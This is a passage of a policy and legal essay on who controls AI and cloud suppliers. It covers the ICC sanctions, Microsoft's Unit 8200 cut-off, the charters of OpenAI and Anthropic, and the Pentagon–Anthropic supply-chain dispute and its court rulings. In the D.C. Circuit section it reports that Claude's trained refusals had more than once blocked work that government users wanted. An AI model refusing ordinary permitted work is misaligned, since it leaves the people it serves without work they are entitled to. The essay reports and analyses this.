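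Software is an exception, at least for now. The US Treasury issued a separate licence for telecommunications and business software on the same day, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026) on Mr. Sanctions, a sanctions lawyer's blog. The licence has no end date, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a summary of a Dutch newspaper report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. But the Treasury can withdraw it, so the court can keep using American software only with the permission of a government that has promised to cripple the court.

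### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 had been storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2022. Microsoft opened a review on 15 August, and on 25 September it ended the unit's access to some storage and AI services because its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

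In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explains how the company reached this decision. He says that, out of respect for the customer's privacy, Microsoft examined only its own accounts, emails and other business records, not the customer's files. He thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not look up. A supplier that promises not to read its customers' data cannot easily tell when they break its rules, so it may depend on leaks and reporters to enforce them.

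Microsoft enforced its own rule, but the cut-off apparently did the unit little harm and probably did not end the surveillance. The unit seems to have moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to intelligence sources in the *Guardian*'s follow-up, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Israeli military officials also told reporters that they had backed up the data beforehand, according to Lawfare. Microsoft continued to sell the defence ministry other products.

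### Would a company dare to refuse a state?

Milward told the MPs that a company which willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long, and that the United States had no interest in damaging one of its largest exports. These are good reasons to expect cut-offs to be rare. But the cases show that companies sometimes refuse states, and that their willingness to do so depends on what the state can do to them.

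| Decision | Who could have overruled the company | What happened, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX refuses coverage near Crimea, 2022 | The US president, by Musk's account | Nobody reversed it in time for the attack |
| SpaceX cuts coverage around Kherson, 2022 (according to Reuters) | Possibly the US government, had it known | The press revealed it after almost 3 years |
| SpaceX's network serves Russian troops | The US government | SpaceX and Ukraine stopped it about 2 years after the first reports |
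| Khan loses his Microsoft account, 2025 | Only US authorities could lift the sanctions | The ICC replaced Microsoft's software after about 19 months |
| Microsoft hosts Unit 8200's recordings | US or Dutch authorities, in principle | Microsoft acted 50 days after the press report, about 3 years after the system began |

Ukraine could not punish SpaceX because it had no comparable supplier. Israel could switch suppliers, but Microsoft could afford to lose one unit's business. The US government could prosecute Microsoft's staff, and the company complied. Even pressure from the US government does not always work. In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite the likely consequences.

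Fear can also make a company refuse more than the law requires. In September 2026, before the United States had sanctioned the court itself, the Dutch cloud company ProcoliX dropped its ICC contracts because it feared sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). ProcoliX was the kind of European supplier the court might have hoped to rely on instead of Microsoft.

### Contracts, statutes and other suppliers

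Weeks before the news about Khan's email, Microsoft had promised its European customers more protection, including a copy of its source code in a Swiss vault. Baauw, a Dutch critic, told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that the copy was no use to him as a customer, according to NL Times. In February 2026 Milward described contractual commitments to defend government customers in American courts, a new governance structure in the EU, and a version of Azure that can run some work temporarily without a connection to Microsoft.

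A contract best protects a customer against a supplier that changes its mind. The Pentagon's Starlink deal probably gave some Ukrainian units this protection. But no contract can oblige a company to break its home country's criminal law, and a promise to sue the US government does not keep the service running during the case. Allied governments had no contractual remedy when the June 2026 order shut down two Anthropic models.

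European governments could also use the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU lists. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it the "nuclear option", though he had asked the European Commission to be ready to use it quickly for the ICC. When the EU invoked it in 2018 against American sanctions on Iran, large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. American law matters most here, and three ICC judges are suing in the United States to overturn the sanctions on them and the order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

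Competition law could make it easier to leave a supplier before any crisis. Britain's competition authority is investigating whether Microsoft's business software has a market position strong enough to justify special rules. Microsoft (2026) says it faces vigorous competition. Special rules might make switching cheaper but could not stop a foreign government from ordering a cut-off.

Switching suppliers protects a customer only if the new supplier is beyond the reach of the government the customer fears. ProcoliX was Dutch but still within reach. OpenDesk is safer because its code is public, so the ICC can keep running its copy even if the developer withdraws. Similarly, a government can keep running an AI model if it holds the weights.

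For office software, this need not cost much. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which is replacing Microsoft's products with open-source ones, expected in late 2025 to spend €9 million on the change in 2026 and save more than €15 million in licence fees. Satellites are far more expensive. When the EU signed the contract for its own network, IRIS², in December 2024, it planned about 290 satellites for €10.6 billion, with service from around 2030. The French company Eutelsat already runs a smaller rival to Starlink, but in April 2025 it had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, while Starlink had roughly 50,000.

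The strongest protection is therefore a replacement that the customer can run itself and has tested before the cut-off, if one exists. For frontier AI, as for satellites, the replacement is likely to be worse than the original. Until Europe has something comparable to Starlink, Ukraine's best protection is probably a published contract funded by several governments, so that no single government or company could end the service quietly.

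Easy switching also has a drawback for the public, because it protected Unit 8200 from Microsoft's rules just as it protected the ICC from the US government. A company's refusal can restrain a state only if the state cannot buy the same service elsewhere, and in that case the company has the kind of power SpaceX had over Ukraine.

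## Company charters as a limit: OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

A company's charter is the legal document that sets out its purpose and who elects its directors. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual structures intended to keep the pursuit of profit from overriding safety. These structures matter most where no statute limits what a company may build or release. Whether they bind anyone depends on who can enforce them. For example, OpenAI's directors used their legal authority to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but had to reinstate him within a week.

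### OpenAI's nonprofit and the profit cap

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations turned out to be far too small. In 2019 the directors moved the work into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion.

The nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, kept full control of the subsidiary and had no apparent duty to make money for its investors. OpenAI also capped investors' profits at a multiple of what they put in. The first investors' cap was 100 times, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a legal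 analysis of both companies.

### Why the board could not dismiss Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and they seem to have worried that he was releasing products too hastily. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news only minutes before it was announced.

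Investors and senior managers pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft said it would hire him and colleagues who joined him. By 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace him. On 22 November the board gave in, Altman returned, and three of the four directors left.

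During the dispute, a senior manager told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That may have been legally sound, but it was a poor plan because the staff would have carried on the same research at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any control over it. The directors had no way to replace 700 people as they could one man. They also explained their decision so briefly that outsiders had little reason to support them.

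OpenAI's employees acted as a check, much as officials do when they refuse an order. But they overruled the board responsible for restraining the company, and many of them owned stakes that would have become worthless if the company had collapsed.

Fried and Reiter compare the episode with one at Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors moved to end sales in the West Bank. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there. Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases self-appointed guardians endangered investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while Sutskever, Murati and other safety-minded researchers eventually left.

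The paper concludes that guardians can do too much as well as too little. OpenAI is an awkward example because its directors were legally independent of investors, but in practice they could not carry out a decision that the staff and Microsoft opposed.

### The attorneys general and the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's nonprofit would have kept a large stake but lost control. OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

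The two state attorneys general got their authority over OpenAI from charity law. A charity has no owners who could sue if its directors gave away its assets, so a state's attorney general can act on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity, and its control of the business was one of its assets. The attorneys general could therefore influence who controlled a frontier AI company without relying on any law about AI.

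The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025 and abolished the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and the right to more shares if the company reaches a certain value. Microsoft received 27%, and other investors and staff 47%. The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.
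- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and ignore profit.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

The committee's veto is the most valuable of these powers because it lets the Foundation stop one release without dismissing the chief executive. But the Foundation can hardly supervise the company's board independently, since all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on that board.

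The attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation neglected its mission, but Fried and Reiter suspect these officials may lack the will, means or political influence to do so. They would also need technical expertise to second-guess a decision that a model is safe to release.

### Musk's lawsuit and a possible listing

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued to remove Altman and reverse OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Few other people could have brought such a case, and Musk had a commercial interest in winning it.

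His defeat removed an obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had not decided on the timing. Fried predicted in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that if the Foundation's powers put investors off, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 conditions. Their answer would show how firm those conditions are.

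### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, could choose their company's structure without converting a charity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of stock, which it uses to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. It has up to five trustees, who own no Anthropic shares and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

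That majority was less powerful than it sounds, at least before Anthropic listed its shares. In April 2026 the board had seven directors, and one of the trust's four was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Some decisions could also require the votes of 61% of the directors or the consent of a director elected by investors. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the board, so they could not make those decisions alone. Anthropic had not published the agreement that listed these decisions.

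A supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes this power as a "failsafe" and explains that the required supermajority would grow over time. As of May 2026, Anthropic had not revealed how large a supermajority was needed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

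Fried and Reiter think the failsafe makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear dismissal will compromise. They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really at risk. This is plausible if the danger is obvious, but less so if experts disagree about it and a competitor is about to release a similar model, which is probably more likely.

### Founders, employees and the stock market

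Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the sales, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The listing gave its seven co-founders a new source of power. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a single share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

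The co-founders could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still control that vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of them cannot agree, the special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Employees other than the founders also receive a class of stock that votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic has given a formal vote to the same kind of alliance between executives and staff that defeated OpenAI's board. Outside stockholders, whose interests the failsafe was meant to protect, matter much less than before.

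As of October 2026, the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. The first trustees had included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, but none of these four is known mainly for work in that field. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees may well be good at spotting misconduct, but they would have to rely on others to judge whether a model is dangerous.

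### The revised pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing work on a model if its safety measures were inadequate for the model's dangers. Version 3, from February 2026, weakened that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter cite.

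Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help no one if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead. The company promised more public reporting on risks instead. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told the magazine that the change was further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also criticises the prospectus for playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

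Kaplan's argument is reasonable for one company. If Anthropic paused for six months while OpenAI and Google continued, customers could buy similar models elsewhere, and Anthropic would lose money and influence. But every leading company can reason the same way, so none of them pauses even if all would prefer a general pause. A charter cannot solve this problem because it binds only one company, whereas a law could bind them all.

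The change also shows how little a company gives up by making a voluntary pledge. A promise to pause doesn't restrict the company until a model is dangerous enough to trigger it, and the company can rewrite the promise before then without any outsider's agreement, as it did with version 3.

### Who can enforce a charter

| Who might act | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The body that appoints directors | The Foundation can replace the whole board | The trust can replace the directors it elects, who form a majority |
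| Outside investors | Two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation chooses their successors | The founders' share outvotes them on most matters |
| Founders and staff | Staff have no formal vote as employees, but they forced a reversal in 2023 | They can overrule the trust together, by Mowshowitz's reading |
| Attorneys general | Delaware and California can enforce the Foundation's mission | They have no comparable role |

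Shareholders can also sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its purposes. While the company is unlisted, they need to own 2% of it. At the $852 billion valuation O'Brien gives for OpenAI, that is about $17 billion of stock. For a listed company, Delaware law lowers the requirement to $2 million of stock.

Even then, the directors will usually win, because a court will accept any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Under Delaware law, directors also owe no duty to the people the company's public purpose is meant to benefit. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but an ordinary member of the public cannot sue to enforce it.

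Public authority over OpenAI's structure therefore comes through the two attorneys general. Voters in their states elect them, but the rest of the country has no say. Florida is suing OpenAI over harms to users, but it has no similar power over the company's structure.

This public check exists only because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic's trust is not a charity, and large, long-standing stockholders can enforce its terms. When Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI to found their own companies, neither gave outside guardians any power, according to Gioino. Founders who have watched OpenAI negotiate with two states have good reason not to start with a nonprofit, so this check will probably not spread unless legislators require it.

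### Are guardians better than ordinary owners?

Several other leading developers leave control with their founders. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Unlike these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic at least give some formal power to people whose job is to put safety before profit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can give up some profit, but they would find it hard to justify a large and lasting sacrifice to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can lawfully make such a sacrifice. Anthropic's trustees also have no shares that would gain from a risky release.

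Foundations control many successful companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, but their record is weak evidence about AI. Novo Nordisk's foundation needs the company's profits to pay for its charitable work, so it seldom has a reason to oppose them. The foundation or trust overseeing an AI company may have to reject a profitable product. Fried acknowledged to Gioino that nobody has yet tested Anthropic's arrangement under that kind of pressure.

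The main democratic objection is that these guardians answer to no electorate. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". When Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, he was unelected too, but a president had nominated him, the Senate had confirmed him, and Congress could change the law that defined his job. No elected body appoints Anthropic's trustees or writes their mandate. The objection is a reason to want public law as well as guardians, but not to prefer ordinary shareholder control, since shareholders are not an electorate either.

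Automation could also change who holds power in practice. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, which could eventually make many of its researchers replaceable. OpenAI's board failed to keep Altman out in 2023 because the company could not function without its staff. A board that could replace staff with AI might have succeeded, but a chief executive with the same ability could ignore a staff revolt over safety.

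## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the terms of military use

Anthropic's terms of use, unlike its charter, bind customers such as the Pentagon. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two of those terms for military work. When the company refused, the government tried to bar it from all federal business and to stop military contractors from dealing with it. A court in San Francisco struck down most of these penalties, but an appeals court in Washington upheld one that keeps Anthropic's Claude models out of Pentagon systems.

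### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

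Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic could not directly enforce these limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. To fix a problem, it had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested before use. Anthropic therefore had much less power over the Pentagon than SpaceX had over Ukraine's army. It could complain, refuse to supply the next model, or train that model differently.

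In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

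The dispute worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, a military contractor, about Claude's part in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the question raised concerns that the company might make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

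### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is indispensable.

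Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would stop a military caterer from using Claude for its accounts.

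Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had already begun removing Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the full penalties could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

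On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces, out of concern about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives an excluded supplier 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

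### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin acted first, issuing an injunction on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. It suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive and on 8 April refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

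On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. Her main findings were these:

- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael's own assessment said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- **Fair procedure.** Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand, and the government showed no emergency that would excuse this.
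- **The meaning of section 3252.** The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.
- **The boycott.** The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

Lin also found signs that the official reasons were a pretext. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he dropped that claim and warned instead about changes hidden in future versions. By August, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to installed models.

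She rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. The company had not identified clearly enough which limit on those powers he had broken.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

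The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that those refusals had more than once blocked work that government users wanted. Katsas did not think it mattered that Anthropic could not switch off installed models, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would shape what those versions refused.

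This is a reasonable account of how a developer influences its models, but the main example is weak. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. According to Lin's order, Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and nothing in the evidence suggests the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

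Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception and intent to subvert, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She did not think Congress meant it to cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose. Henderson's reading seems better, because the majority's definition could cover every leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

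### Why the courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, in effect | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was a hearing necessary beforehand? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
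| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The two laws are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the Constitution's protections for free speech and fair procedure are the same in both courts, so the wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about those protections.

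On speech, the government pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was penalised only after it refused the contract term. Lin answered that the two bans were as old as the campaigning, and that nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk until the argument became public. The timing cannot show whether the penalty was for the refusal or for criticising the government, because Amodei did both in the same statement.

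The breadth of the penalties is better evidence, because a department that merely wanted a different contract did not need a government-wide ban or a boycott by its contractors. Lin was reviewing all of these measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks much more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

The D.C. Circuit held that any procedural error was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. A reply is less likely to change a decision that has already been made, especially when the official has publicly announced that it is final. Five weeks earlier, the same court had ruled that the government should have given the company Hesai a hearing before listing it as a "Chinese military company", and Lin relied on that case.

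### Appeals and practice since the rulings

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

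The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction has been on hold pending the Washington case. Neither side has announced a settlement, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, but Anthropic can still sell to civilian agencies.

The government has not behaved as if Anthropic were dangerous. In April 2026 it began working with the company on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using it. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a "hostile party", even if officials reasonably decided that finding flaws in software carries less risk than planning a battle.

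### Should a supplier have a say?

Hegseth's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a defence secretary, but the public cannot remove Anthropic's directors. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in a statement from the institute, he objects to a company embedding itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

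Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. But the arrangement would still be a bad one for an officer facing incoming missiles. Given Musk's reported order to cut off Ukrainian troops near Kherson, no government should want to depend on a supplier's permission during a battle.

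Anthropic replies that it never claimed authority over military decisions. It said openly what it would not sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A customer can plan around a limit it knows about when it signs the contract, which Ukraine's army could not do at Kherson.

These positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Anthropic can refuse to sell an unrestricted model, and the Pentagon can then decline the deal. The positions conflict only if the government may also punish Anthropic for refusing. Accountability does little to justify such punishment, since ending the contract would have given Hegseth all the control over military operations that he said he needed.

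The government answers that ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products. Lin noted that Michael's assessment never mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors.

### What "lawful" leaves open

An "any lawful use" clause gives the public as much protection as the law does. For AI surveillance, that may not be much.

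The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. In 2018 the Supreme Court extended this requirement to long-term location records that police demand from a phone company. That ruling did not deal with records an agency buys. Data brokers sell information about where people go and what they read online, and American intelligence agencies have bought some of it.

Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for a million people. An analyst might need a day to work out from one person's record where she worships, whom she meets and which protests she attended. Doing this for everyone would take about 4,000 analysts a full year, so the agency would have to choose its targets even if no law required it to. With AI it could examine everyone, and each step might be as lawful as before, which is the gap Amodei described to the Pentagon.

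There is also little law on autonomous weapons. The main American rule is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, and because it is department policy, a defence secretary can rewrite it.

In a secret programme, the executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, because the people affected do not know that they have anything to challenge. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop a company criticising the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no, though Lin thought the law was already settled.

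Company terms also have gaps. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed definition, and Anthropic gave up most of its other military restrictions when the Pentagon asked. One advantage of an "any lawful use" clause is that a congressional ban on a use would apply to every supplier's model at once.

### What rival companies accepted

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract also accommodated its objections to domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

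The wording OpenAI published on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so it added little to the requirement that use be lawful. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was largely "safety theater". A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI said the Pentagon had agreed to add an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data.

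That addition comes close to one of the limits Anthropic wanted. Because of the word "intentional", it may not cover information that an agency gathers on Americans while looking for something else. But if the Pentagon could accept such a limit from OpenAI, it is hard to see why Anthropic's version made the company a threat to national security.

xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Michael said that month that his department had been "single-threaded" on one AI supplier in its classified systems and would never be so again, as Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* reports.

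Because the Pentagon has several suppliers, it can also pass over a company that sets limits, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling discourages the others from setting any. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Some people in the industry saw a risk to themselves. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations. One of these, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

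### What Congress did

Both sides said they were defending the law, so Congress is the obvious body to settle the dispute. A statute could ban AI surveillance of Americans no matter which company supplied the model, even if the model's weights were published. It would also meet Hegseth's objection to rule by "unelected tech executives". O'Keefe proposes a stricter version, in which Congress would approve sensitive uses of AI one by one.

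Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March 2026 to set limits on military AI. Congress had not enacted either of Anthropic's two bans when the courts ruled, so judges had to apply supply-chain laws to a dispute about surveillance and weapons.

Congress also had a simpler check. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered before making a designation and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures. The committees did not ask for more information, and almost six months later Lin held that the letters broke the law.

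## The European Union's AI Act: rules made by a legislature

Unlike the United States, the European Union (EU) has a general statute on advanced AI. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Parliament, whose members citizens elect directly, passed it together with the Council, in which ministers from the 27 national governments vote. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the proposal and now enforces the rules on general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine the developers of these models and restrict the models' sale in Europe. By early December it had sent many questions but imposed no fines.

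### Which models the Act covers

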